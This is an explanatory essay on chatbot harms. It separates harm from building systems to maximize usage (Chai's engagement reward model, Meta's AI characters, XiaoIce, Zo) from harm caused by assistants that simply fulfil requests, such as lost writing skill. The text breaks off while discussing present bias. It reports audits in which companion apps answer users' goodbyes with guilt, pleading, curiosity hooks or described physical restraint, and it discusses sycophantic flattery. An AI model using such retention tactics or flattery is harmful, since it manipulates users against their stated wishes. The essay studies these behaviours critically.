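# Harm from chatbots built to maximize use and harm from assistants that only do what they are asked

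## Two sources of harm and the test that separates them

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are chatbots offered for any task. Companion apps, such as Replika, Chai and Character.AI, are sold as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Users, their families and researchers have linked chatbots to dependence, delusion, lost skills, regretted decisions and deaths. Some of this harm may come from developers building their systems to increase usage. Some could arise even from an assistant that only carried out its users' sincere requests. The two sources require different evidence and remedies, so anyone explaining a particular harm needs a way to tell which source it came from.

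Suppose a woman uses two chatbots. At half past eleven at night she types goodnight to a companion app, and the character replies that there is something it has never told anyone. She stays another hour. The developer trained the app on a signal that rewarded longer chats, and replies like this one lengthen them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found manipulative replies to 37% of the farewells it tested on popular companion apps. During the day the woman uses a general-purpose assistant to write difficult messages, such as a complaint to her landlord or an apology to her sister. She asks for every message and is pleased with the results, but three years later she can no longer write such a message herself. Nobody trained this assistant to bring her back. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million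 conversations with Claude, describes a related harm, in which users sent messages the assistant had drafted and then regretted it.

### Where a usage measure can enter

Developers make a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, a large neural network learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. The result, called a base model, can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers written by people or existing models. The next stage is reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. Sharma and colleagues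 explain that developers commonly obtain such a score by training a separate "preference model" to predict which answers people would choose.

The A/B test, run before release, compares what random groups of users do when given different versions of a product. In its tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns".

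A usage measure is a number such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. Pre-training offers little opportunity to use one, since the model has no users yet, but every later stage does. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such measures at several stages in building the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the declared goal of increasing user engagement. The team trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a given reply. They used its predictions, along with predictions of thumbs-up reactions, to choose which replies the next version would learn from. They then judged new versions in seven-day A/B tests on "breadth", the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active, and "depth", the average amount of use among people who used the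 product at all. They also replaced one reinforcement-learning method with another because engagement was higher in the same kind of test. The main reward in reinforcement learning came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they found them, so it reflected their judgment rather than measured usage.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that engagement metrics can steer human designers as well as training algorithms. A designer who tries two welcome messages and keeps whichever brings more people back the next day has optimized the product for engagement without changing the model's training.

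A thumbs-up may resemble a usage measure, but it records that a person liked an answer, not that they stayed or returned. Training on people's ratings of answers, or on their choices between answers, is approval training. It can produce sycophancy (agreement or flattery that sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests) even if the developer never looked at a usage figure.

A company can also track usage without optimizing for it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. Return visits are a usage measure whatever the reason for counting them, but the count doesn't change the model until someone trains on it or uses it to choose a version.

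### Doing what the user asked

Engagement optimization means training, selecting or designing a system to increase a measure of usage. Faithful request-serving means doing what the user sincerely asked, as the user meant it, without aiming to increase usage or win approval. A request is sincere if it expresses what the user wants at the time and the system did not produce it through deception or pressure. The woman's requests for messages are sincere, but they would not be if the assistant had first told her, falsely, that her own drafts were embarrassing.

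A transcript does not always show which kind of request it contains. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. This influence alone does not make a request insincere, since good advice also changes what people ask next. The investigator has to look for deception or pressure in the earlier replies.

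Faithfully serving requests is closely related to what AI safety researchers now usually call intent alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with the person it works for, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes apples is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned assistant can therefore do damage by mistake, for instance by misreading an instruction or missing a side effect.

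An assistant that means well and makes no mistakes can still leave its user worse off, as the message-writing case shows. The assistant understood each request and wrote a good message, and the messages worked, so no single session contains an error to correct. The woman was worse off because she missed out on practice, and each time she wanted the message more than the practice.

A defender of the definition could reply that "what H wants" could include what she wants for her own abilities, and that a perceptive assistant would notice the pattern and offer to teach her. Christiano expects an aligned assistant to try to clarify a person's preferences when the matter is important enough to justify the interruption. But she may sincerely answer that she is busy and just wants the message, and say the same the next week. The assistant must then either override her by insisting on a lesson or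 comply while her skill keeps fading. Christiano concedes that "what H wants" is an even more troublesome phrase than "trying", and here the definition does not settle whether her wish at the time or her judgment three years later should count.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals and long-term wellbeing. It accepts reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Anthropic sees nothing wrong with supplying it unless the person has said they want to improve. This standard is more demanding than doing what the user asks, because it requires estimating what the user would think later.

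Losing a skill is not always a harm. Sharma and colleagues, for example, do not count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The woman is worse off because the messages, including those to her sister, were hers to write, and she minds that she cannot write them.

### Harms that build up with repetition

The loss of her skill is a cumulative harm, one that builds up over many interactions, none of which need be harmful alone. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists effects of chatbots that grow, or only appear, with continued use, and gives a reason for each. Skills fade from lack of practice, which no single session can reveal. Emotional attachment deepens as the system remembers more about the user. Emotional dependence appears only under sustained use, as the user's social habits shift. Delusions can harden as agreeable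 replies accumulate in a conversation, even when the same system handles the same content safely in a short exchange. Compulsive use becomes more frequent and heavier over time. Beliefs and goals may drift in steps too small to notice.

Li and colleagues describe the general pattern as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of interactions. They warn against treating repetition as proof of harm, because repeated use can also strengthen learning or provide real support. An investigator therefore has to name the bad outcome and connect it to the use. Both papers are arguments about what to look for, and neither estimates how common these harms are.

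Harms that build up slowly can have different sources. Mitchell and colleagues mention two examples from older technologies. Recommender systems tuned for immediate engagement can foster addictive use, while GPS navigation can erode people's sense of direction even though it gives drivers the route they asked for. A remedy designed for one of these harms would do little about the other.

### The two questions

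The test that separates the sources consists of a usage question and a request question:

1. Would the harm shrink if the developer had built the system without any usage measure?
2. Was the harmful output what the user sincerely asked for?

The usage question is whether the harm would shrink if the product had the same base model, example answers and safeguards, but its makers had never trained, selected or designed anything by time spent, messages or return visits. The comparison is with that imagined product, not with having no chatbot. A smaller harm is enough for a "yes", because a usage measure can make a harm worse without being its only cause. A developer's financial interest in usage is a reason to investigate, but a "yes" requires evidence that the interest shaped the system. Users are badly placed to supply that evidence. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that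 people in long interactions with an assistant cannot reliably tell whether its replies serve them or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged.

The request question is whether the user sincerely asked for the particular output that did the damage. A person who asks for a conversation has not asked for everything the chatbot then produces. Cumulative harm may have no single damaging output, in which case the question is whether the user sincerely asked for the outputs that together caused the harm.

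The answer to either question leaves the other open, so there are four possible results.

| Would the harm shrink without a usage measure? | Did the user sincerely ask for the harmful output? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Usage only |
| No | Yes | Request only |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | Neither |

The delayed goodnight is an example of harm that comes only from maximizing use. Suppose the extra hour becomes a habit and the woman's health suffers from the lost sleep. She had asked to leave, and without the reward for longer chats, the character would probably have said goodnight back.

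She lost her ability to write only because the assistant did what she asked. The assistant would still write the landlord letter if every usage measure were removed, because she wanted a good letter.

Both sources can contribute to the same harm. Suppose a lonely student asks a companion app to play a girlfriend who gets jealous when he goes out, because he finds jealousy flattering. The developer has selected versions of the model by the number of messages users send, and the chosen version acts much more jealous than he had in mind because quarrels produce many messages. He stops seeing his friends. A version selected without the message count would have played a milder character and probably done him less harm. Some harm might remain, because he did ask for a partner who resented his friends.

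Some harm comes from neither source. Suppose a parent asks an assistant for the right dose of a children's medicine and gets a figure ten times too high. The parent wanted the correct dose, and a model trained without usage data could make the same error. A failed safeguard can also cause harm that fits neither source. Suppose a man mentions during a long chat about his business plan that he has not slept for four days and hears voices. The developer had installed a check to interrupt such chats and direct him to a doctor, but a software fault disables it, and the planning continues. He never asked the assistant to skip the check, and removing a usage measure would not have repaired it. An answer of "neither" only rules out two explanations, and the investigator still has to find the fault.

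## Establishing that a system was built to raise usage

It is hard to establish whether a system was built to raise usage, because few outsiders know how a company trains its models or decides which version to release. Investigators usually have to rely on visible evidence: a research paper, a feature of the app, a clingy reply from the chatbot, or a subscription price. The table ranks these from strongest to weakest.

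| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A usage measure in the training reward | The developer pushed the system's replies toward longer or more frequent use | Whether that push produced the reply that did the harm |
| A usage measure that decides between versions | The developer kept whichever version people used more | Which difference between the versions raised usage, and whether it was a harmful one |
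| Interface features that prolong sessions | People stay longer with the feature than without it | Whether the developer wanted longer sessions or a better product |
| Behaviour that resists leaving | The system puts pressure on people who try to go | Where the behaviour came from |
| A business model that profits from use | The company has a motive | Whether the company acted on it |

The evidence is ranked by how directly it shows a decision by the developer. A company that rewards its system for long chats has decided to raise usage. A company that adds a feature has also made a decision, but it may have had another reason. A model's clingy manner is weaker evidence because the model can pick it up without anyone at the company choosing it. A motive is also weaker evidence, since a company can have one for years without acting on it.

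### Chai's reward model

The clearest published case comes from Chai Research, which runs a companion app where people chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an effort to build chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention", meaning the share of users who come back.

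The team started from GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. Having people rank replies by hand is slow and expensive, so the team used users' behavior to label replies automatically as engaging or unengaging. A reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least K more messages, and as unengaging otherwise. With K set to 1, only the last reply in each conversation counted as unengaging, but setting K to 2 worked better.

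These labels record that a user left, but not why. The last reply counts as a failure whether she closed the app because she was bored or because her train had arrived. A goodnight from the bot also counts as a failure if the user then goes to bed, while a reply that draws her back into the conversation counts as a success.

The team used millions of labelled replies to train a second, much smaller model, called a reward model. For a reply r, it estimates

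R(r) = P(r is engaging | r and the conversation so far),

which amounts to the probability that the user will keep talking. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot produced four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The user never saw the other three. The chatbot's own parameters stayed as they were, and the team left training the chatbot on these scores for later. That makes little difference to the user, who only ever received messages that had passed a filter for keeping people in the conversation.

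To test the method, Irvine and colleagues measured mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. In live A/B tests, some users got the chatbot with the reward model and others got it without. Reward models that did well went on to a thirty-day test with groups of at least 10,000 new users each. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Both figures are relative, so if 10 of every 100 new users would have opened the app on the thirtieth day without the method, about 13 would with it. Each tenfold increase in labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the gains had not levelled off at 24 million replies.

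One of the thirty-day tests compared three reward models that each predicted something different. Chai's app has a button for asking the bot to try again, and the team treated not pressing it as a sign that the user was satisfied.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
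| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that users did not reject improved retention twice as much as choosing replies that kept people talking, though it barely lengthened conversations. The paper's two headline figures therefore come from different systems. The reward model that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by about 17%.

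The control group is the most useful part of the experiment for the usage question. Its members talked to the same model, with the same training on novels, but without the usage reward. This is very nearly the comparison needed, although the team had also picked novels because they made replies more captivating. Irvine and colleagues counted messages and return visits but did not measure harm, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra use made anyone lose sleep or friends. Their paper shows that Chai built a system to raise usage and that it worked. It describes Chai's system in 2023, and the company may build its current models differently.

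### Choosing versions by how much people use them

Microsoft had announced a usage target years earlier. In May 2014 it released the social chatbot XiaoIce in China as a companion with which people would form lasting emotional ties. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a conversation as a chain of decisions. At each turn the bot picks a reply or a skill, such as recommending a song, and the best policy maximizes the expected number of turns per session, which is the reward in mathematical terms. In practice, the team reports that it worked by trial and error, keeping what held existing users and trying new skills to attract more. XiaoIce is therefore mainly an example of choosing between designs by usage. The average session grew from 5 turns in the first generation to 23 in the fourth, and XiaoIce had more than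 660 million active users by 2018.

A product built to maximize use over months can still limit the length of each session. Zhou and colleagues averaged the number of turns in XiaoIce's conversations over one to six months and also counted active users, because a bot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but few people return to it. They added skills that shortened sessions, such as controlling household devices, because these made XiaoIce more useful and strengthened users' attachment to it. After finding conversations that had run for many hours, the longest for more than 29, they cut off each session at 30 minutes to protect users' health.

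Zo, a Microsoft chatbot related to XiaoIce, chatted with people in North America from 2016 to 2019. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) reports that Microsoft wanted to entertain people and to learn how to increase engagement with different groups of them. Analysts read the complete chat logs of 2,000 users and sorted the users by motive. The developers had regarded Zo's games and other skills as a main attraction and released a new one every week. But the people who came for skills averaged only 7.5 exchanges per session, while the few who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged 40. This is good evidence that Microsoft wanted to increase engagement, but weaker evidence that Zo was built to do so, because studying what keeps users chatting changes a product only when somebody acts on the findings.

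Meta did act on such findings when it built its AI characters. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased use, the best by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12. A reward model rated its replies above the old ones 71% of the time, which was unusually high, but depth of use fell by 2.9%. Despite its high score, the team treated the version as a failure because use had fallen, and afterwards aimed to keep such scores below 65%.

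Meta's case also shows why an investigator should ask about every stage of development. The team decided against using its predictions of user behaviour directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, because a model could too easily exploit quirks in the predictions. An investigator who asked only about that reward would learn that it did not include usage, but not that the team had used a usage measure to help select training examples and to evaluate the finished versions.

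An A/B test evaluates a whole version of a model, and a version can win for good reasons. Between the second and eighth versions of Meta's model, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Users may stay longer with a character that behaves as they specified, so some of the added use may reflect better service. To attribute a harm to choosing versions by usage, an investigator has to show that the harmful trait became more common because it raised usage.

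### Features that prolong a session

Some features keep people in a conversation without changing what the model has learned to say. These features are weaker evidence than a usage target, because almost any improvement can prolong a session. Irvine and colleagues found that delaying Chai's replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and by two seconds, 6%. Fast replies therefore prolong sessions, but they do not prove that a company set out to trap its users.

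Pictures in Meta's chats are a harder case. In one version, users could ask a character for an image, and breadth of use rose by 1.7%. In the next, the model could also send images without being asked, and Nie and colleagues credit this with much of a further 2.1% rise. People may have liked the unrequested pictures, so an outsider who saw only the feature couldn't tell that it was built to raise usage. The evidence for that comes from the team, which declared engagement as its goal and reported the feature's success in those terms.

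A feature that interrupts a session is equally ambiguous. In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that ask users during long sessions whether it is a good time for a break. The reminders suggest that the company doesn't want every session to last as long as possible, but as XiaoIce's time limit shows, a company that interrupts sessions can still want people to return.

### Replies that resist a goodbye

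The best evidence on how chatbots behave when users try to leave comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Of real conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, 23% contained a farewell. The share was about 12% both for Flourish, a wellness companion, and for a companion built for an earlier study. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and in some groups of the longest conversations, more than half contained one. Manipulative replies to goodbyes can therefore reach only a minority of conversations, but heavy users are the most exposed to them.

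For the audit, the researchers tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges with the companion, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the answer. They did this 200 times on each app, and two of them classified the answers by hand.

The study found six tactics in the manipulative replies. The most common, used in 34% of them, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion claimed to be hurt, pressed the user for an answer or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. Some replies described physically holding the user back, and a few ignored the goodbye.

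PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. The headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Across all 1,200 farewells, including those to Flourish, the share is 31%.

Clinging replies to goodbyes are a poor guide to how a company trained its model. Chai had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps, even though its own paper documents a reward for usage. The app may have changed in the two years between that paper and the audit.

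The audit collected the companions' real replies to simulated users after four exchanges, and people who have talked to a chosen character for months may get different replies. The audit also doesn't establish what caused the replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they result from optimization, developers' instructions to the model or side effects of fine-tuning.

Role-play data could produce these pleas to stay without any usage reward. Romantic fiction has many lovers who beg each other to stay, and one reply in the audit, in which the character grabs the user by the arm, reads like a stage direction. A model can also learn the habit from ordinary chat, because people say such things to each other. Zhou and colleagues give a sample conversation as an example of empathy in which a tired user says goodnight, XiaoIce answers that it is not sleepy yet, and the two talk for about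 thirty more turns, although XiaoIce also suggests going to bed. Zo, which used XiaoIce's technology, drew on an index of more than 80 million exchanges that its engineers had collected from public forums.

Usage could also affect a chatbot's behavior through the choice of character. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked at random from the popular characters on the screen. If users spend more time with possessive characters and an app promotes popular characters, the app is selecting for possessiveness based on usage, even if usage data was never used to change the model.

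Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay, but it does not show why other apps apply that pressure. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, its app has a wellness purpose, and it offers a single companion, while most of the others offer many. Any of these differences could explain why its app does not pressure users to stay.

#### What the replies do to people

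De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work in experiments with 3,300 US adults. In the first, participants chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion that ran on GPT-4 and then sent a farewell. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After the neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The finding that manipulation produced up to 14 times more engagement comes from this comparison. The multiple is large because people sent almost no messages after the neutral goodbye, and the extra time averaged only 82 seconds. The other four tactics had smaller effects, but all clearly produced more engagement than the neutral goodbye.

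Participants also rated how they had felt. Curiosity accounted for much of the extra use after the hint of something more to come. Anger accounted for extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies, as people stayed to object. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra use. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued past a manipulative reply and found that 75% of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, the hint had the same effect after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

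These results also show that the participants did not sincerely request the extra conversation. They had asked to leave, and most of those who stayed asked again.

A third experiment makes it harder to infer from clinging replies that a system was built to raise usage. People read one of the replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after a companion pleaded that it existed only for them, and 74 after it tried to restrain them. The curiosity hook averaged 43, about the same as the neutral goodbye. A company that selected its models for retention over several months would have reason to remove the pleading and restraining replies and keep the hook. Yet pleading and restraint made up about a third of the manipulative replies in the audit, more than twice the hook's share. This pattern fits training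 on role-play data, or a reward for prolonging the current session, better than careful optimization for retention.

### Motives and return visits

A business model is the weakest evidence on the list because companies with the same motive can build very different products. De Freitas and colleagues point out that companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which benefit from people staying. But only some of this income depends on how long people use the app. Advertisers pay for attention, so every extra hour can bring in money. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same for one hour as for fifty, and each reply adds to the company's computing bill. The company needs her to renew, but may prefer that she send fewer messages in the meantime.

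Renewals depend on people coming back, but a return visit is ambiguous in a way that a delayed goodbye is not, because people return to both good dictionaries and slot machines. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes in its discussion of XiaoIce that information systems have long treated the number of sessions per user as a sign of long-term engagement and the number of turns per session as a sign of short-term engagement. Neither number measures what the person came for.

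People returned to Zo for different reasons, which a count of sessions doesn't record. Among users who showed any real interest, Brinkman and Grudin classed 31% as coming for conversation and 16% as trolls, who were trying to make Zo say something offensive. Trolls averaged 4.7 sessions, slightly more than the 4.0 for people who came for conversation. People who wanted a friend averaged 12.2. Some users practised their English, and one group kept returning for a single function, such as rolling virtual dice for a game they were playing elsewhere. A developer who trained on return visits would have rewarded whatever served any of these people, including the trolls.

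In Chai's comparison of reward models, the one that favoured replies users did not reject raised retention more than the one that favoured longer conversations. This also suggests that many people return because they like the replies they get, but liking a reply does not prove that it did them good. To find out whether people return because the chatbot is useful or because they feel compelled to, an investigator needs to know what they did when they came back and whether they later thought the time was well spent.

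### Do developers optimize every language model for engagement?

Critics often say that chatbots are built to raise usage. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *Engagement-Optimized Care* that language models "are optimized for continuous engagement". They interviewed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support, some of whom also kept diaries or joined focus groups. Many had started with practical tasks and gradually begun confiding in the chatbot, often because they couldn't afford therapy or their friends seemed tired of listening. Some described becoming dependent on it.

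The study is good evidence of how reliance develops. Its evidence of optimization is a list of features: human-like manner, flattery, constant availability, personalization and the lack of a natural stopping point. These rank in the lower half, and each has another possible origin. Training for approval can produce flattery. A program on a server is available at all hours by default. Users may want an assistant to remember them so they don't have to repeat themselves. Interviews with users cannot show which signals a developer rewarded.

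Not all language models are built to raise usage. Base models, for example, are not. Nie and colleagues at Meta treat optimizing for engagement as a departure from common practice. They contrast their models, which they "optimized directly for product engagement metrics", with utility-focused models that developers tune to do well on standard tests. Every company with a popular chatbot could still be using a usage measure somewhere in its development, but the companies' own publications only partly support that claim.

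Chai, Microsoft and Meta have each described a product with an explicit usage target. Less is publicly known about Character.AI and Replika. Nie and colleagues call their methods opaque, and outsiders have had to rely mostly on the apps' behaviour and business models, along with internal documents that have come out in lawsuits. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a standard for acceptable reliance, but that standard governs how the model behaves and does not describe what the company measures.

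OpenAI's statement of August 2025 is the most direct answer from the maker of a general-purpose assistant to the question of whether its product was built to raise usage. The company rejects time spent as a measure of success and says that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". The reason it gives is commercial, that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe long-term. The company had withdrawn an over-agreeable update earlier that year, and it says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. On the same day, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announcing that the product was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March.

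A large number of users does not prove that a company had a usage target, but the statement leaves room for one, because the company still tracks return visits. Microsoft also accepted shorter sessions with XiaoIce in order to increase long-term use. A company can sincerely want people to finish quickly and still choose the version that brings more of them back.

OpenAI has not said how much usage patterns count when it decides whether to release a version. A record of its release decisions would settle the matter, especially any case in which two versions performed about equally well on accuracy and safety and the company chose the one with more returning users. If such cases exist, ChatGPT belongs in the second row of the table. If the company only monitors how many users return, a "yes" to the usage question would need other evidence.

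## How a series of acceptable requests can end in regret

Customers could regret how they used a product even if the company that made it ignored usage. People sometimes make a long series of choices, each of which they prefer to the alternative, and end up in a situation they would pay to get out of. Philosophers and economists described this pattern long before today's chatbots, in settings where nobody was trying to keep people using a product.

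### The self-torturer

The standard example comes from Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference between them. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then either stays put or moves up one setting and gets $10,000. He may never move down.

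In the first week he compares setting 0 with setting 1. They feel the same, and 1 comes with $10,000, so he moves up. He reasons the same way in the second week, when he compares 1 with 2. The reasoning is just as good at 700, when he is already in pain, because 701 feels no worse than 700. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0.

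He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call such circular preferences intransitive. (Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that this can happen even though the man's preferences never change. He also knows what each step will do to him, and nobody else has to gain when he advances.

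The woman who hands her difficult messages to an assistant is in a similar position. Delegating one more makes no noticeable difference to how well she writes, and it frees part of her evening. She is better off than Quinn's man in that she can start practising again. But she can't find out in advance what writing a letter will be like in three years, whereas he can feel every setting before he moves to it.

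### Deciding in advance where to stop

The usual reply to Quinn is that a rational person would make a plan and keep to it. The man would look at the whole dial in the first week, choose a setting with a good balance of money and pain, say 300, and stop there. Stopping is hard because 301 feels the same as 300 and pays another $10,000. Quinn answered that a reasonable plan still binds a person who correctly anticipated all the facts when making it, and at 300 the man has learned nothing new. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that a planner should consider how he will view his choice at the end. If the man moves to 301 only because he prefers it, the same reason will take him to 302 and beyond, and he can foresee that he will regret it.

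White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this reply covers only people who made a plan. If the man never picks a setting and just assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, he can end up at 1,000 without having broken any plan, yet he has clearly gone wrong. White proposes judging his choices by the plan he could reasonably have adopted at the outset, whether or not he adopted one. This standard suits users of assistants better, since few people decide before opening a chatbot that they will stop at the fiftieth letter.

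Philosophers also disagree about whether any single step is a mistake. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that none has to be. They see the man's goal of a fairly painless life as vague, like the goal of writing a good book. No particular hour of work is necessary for the book, but someone who skips every hour won't write it. They place the man's failure in the whole pattern of his choices.

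In *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, Budolfson (2024) sets out the opposing view, which standard economics supports. Each $10,000 is worth less to the man than the one before, because he is getting richer, while each increase in current does him about as much harm as the last. At some setting, the next increase must therefore start to do him more harm than the money does him good. Every increase past that point is a mistake, though one too small for him to notice.

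On either view, an investigator shouldn't expect to find one message that did the damage. Budolfson doubts that anyone could find the best setting in advance, and recommends advancing until the best point has clearly passed, then stopping. That advice is harder to apply here because it relies on feeling the harm as it grows. A person who delegates all her writing discovers how much skill she has lost only when she has to write something herself.

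### The cost of delegating

In an invented example, a trainee at an insurance firm writes short reports. Giving one to an assistant saves her 30 minutes, but the missed practice adds 6 seconds to every report she later writes unaided. She will write 500 of those, because her next employer doesn't allow assistants. Each report she delegates therefore adds 50 minutes (500 × 6 seconds) to her later work, 20 minutes more than it saved.

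After 200 delegations, each report she writes without help takes her 20 minutes longer (200 × 6 seconds). Whether she has lost or gained overall depends on how many reports she has to write without help.

| | 500 unaided reports | 50 unaided reports |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by delegating 200 reports | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Extra time spent on later reports | 166 hours 40 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
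| Overall result | Loss of 66 hours 40 minutes | Gain of 83 hours 20 minutes |

The two sides balance at 300 unaided reports. Someone who will rarely work without the assistant is better off delegating, even though she loses just as much skill.

The example is simplified. It treats the loss of speed as permanent, though practice would probably restore some of it, and it values every hour equally, though half an hour on the day of a deadline may be worth more than an hour next year. Only studies of skill loss can provide real figures. The trainee also differs from the self-torturer, because with 500 unaided reports ahead of her, even a single delegation loses her more time than it saves. She can easily miss this, because the loss is spread across those reports at six seconds each.

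Delegating also becomes more attractive as her skill fades. The first delegation saves her 30 minutes. After 200 delegations, she would need 20 minutes more than she did at the start to write a report herself, so delegating the next one saves her 50 minutes, exactly as much time as she will lose later by delegating it. She would have been better off if she had never started delegating, but an adviser who looked only at that report would have no reason to object.

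### Why people accept the bargain

At first, the trainee will delegate whenever she counts the later loss of 50 minutes as less than 30 minutes, or 60% of its true weight. Economists and psychologists have described three ways this can happen.

She may judge each report separately. Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999), in *Choice Bracketing*, call this narrow bracketing and contrast it with broad bracketing, which means assessing the consequences of many choices together. She will say yes if she asks herself whether she wants half an hour back today, but she may say no if she asks whether she wants to become 20 minutes slower at every report. They review evidence that people often fail to bracket broadly when they could. In a shopping experiment by Ellis and Freeman (2024), reported in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, 91% of choices earned the highest possible payoff when a decision came in a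 single part. When it came in two parts, people mostly bought what they would have bought had they considered each part alone. Requests to an assistant come one at a time, which makes narrow bracketing easy. Read and colleagues argue that narrow bracketing sometimes leads to better decisions. A person giving up alcohol, for example, may do better to think only about today.

She may also overlook how today's choice affects later ones. In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) developed a theory of people who keep choosing whatever currently pays best and ignore how their choices affect future payoffs. They noticed that when people complain about their own behaviour, they tend to complain about choices spread over time, such as working too hard, exercising too little or overspending.

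Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, describe an experiment that isolates this effect. Seventeen people had ten minutes to earn money by pressing either of two keys, at two cents a press. After each press they had to wait before pressing again, and the wait was always two seconds shorter for the quicker key than for the slower one. But both waits grew longer the more often the person had pressed the quicker key in the last ten choices. The best strategy was to press the slower key every time, and someone who always pressed the quicker one earned 67% as much. Nobody found the best strategy. All but one participant pressed the quicker key more often than the slower one, and more than 40% pressed it at least nine times out of ten.

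The participants had a hundred practice presses but no explanation of the rule, so many may not have worked it out. But in later experiments, telling people how to maximize their earnings only partly solved the problem. Herrnstein and colleagues also reject melioration as a general theory of human choice, because many people take such effects into account, such as by avoiding drugs for fear of addiction. Their experiments lasted about an hour, so they show that the mistake is easy to make but not how often people make it over years of using an assistant.

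The third possibility is that she sees the whole cost and still prefers the half hour. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, coined the term "present-biased preferences" for the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Asked in February, almost everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 arrives, most people are inclined to put it off. In a simplified version of their model, a person values an option as

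value = benefit now + β × (the sum of all later benefits and costs),

where β is a number between 0 and 1, and a β below 1 means that she favours the present.

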